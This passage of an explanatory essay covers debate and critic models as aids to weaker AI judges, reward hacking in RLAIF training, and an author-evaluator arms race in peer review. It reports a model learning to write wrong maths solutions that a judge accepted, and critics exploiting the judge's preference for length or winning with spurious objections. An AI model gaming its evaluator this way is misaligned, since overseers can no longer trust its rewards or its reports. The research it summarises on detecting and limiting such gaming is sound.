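Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers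 and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so organisers may not need a long debate.

These experiments tested judges' accuracy but did not let authors learn from the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge that had no access to the correct answers. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

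They then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain of two points from adding a critic is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. That matters more, because an organiser without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

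Critics, like authors, can learn what the judge rewards. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit prevented this but also kept critics from explaining some objections clearly. Kenton and colleagues note that in a similar experiment by other researchers, critics won with spurious objections.

### Whether evaluators can keep up

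If authors keep finding new ways to earn high ratings, better feedback to evaluators will keep helping only if evaluators learn faster than authors adapt. This is an inference from the experiments, not a result of any of them. The training experiments described here show what happens when evaluators do not learn, because the judge or reward model stayed fixed while the author learned.

In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records about AI in research and peer review. They found good evidence that authors can manipulate AI-assisted reviews and that journals and conferences respond with new rules, but much less evidence about how authors adapt to those rules.

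Authors usually get feedback faster than evaluators. They may see a rating within days, or within seconds from an AI judge. An evaluator who learns only from forecast outcomes might need a year to discover that one feature predicts accuracy.

Suppose authors need one month to copy any feature that evaluators reward, and evaluators receive a report on their mistakes every six months. After each report, evaluators stop rewarding the copied feature and authors look for another. Evaluators will then give undeserved credit for five months out of every six. With a report every two months, that falls to one month out of every two. An organiser could also slow authors down by limiting how often they can resubmit an explanation and see a new score.

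How quickly authors learn what evaluators reward matters less when they can earn a high rating only by doing better work. If evaluators reward testable predictions, or calculations that they check, authors who adapt have to get them right.

Feedback to evaluators can speed up adaptation, because in many settings the evaluators are also authors. Forecasters in the IARPA tournament rated other people's rationales and wrote their own, and researchers review one another's papers. When they learn from feedback which features predict accuracy, their ratings will improve, but they will also know what to put in their next explanation.
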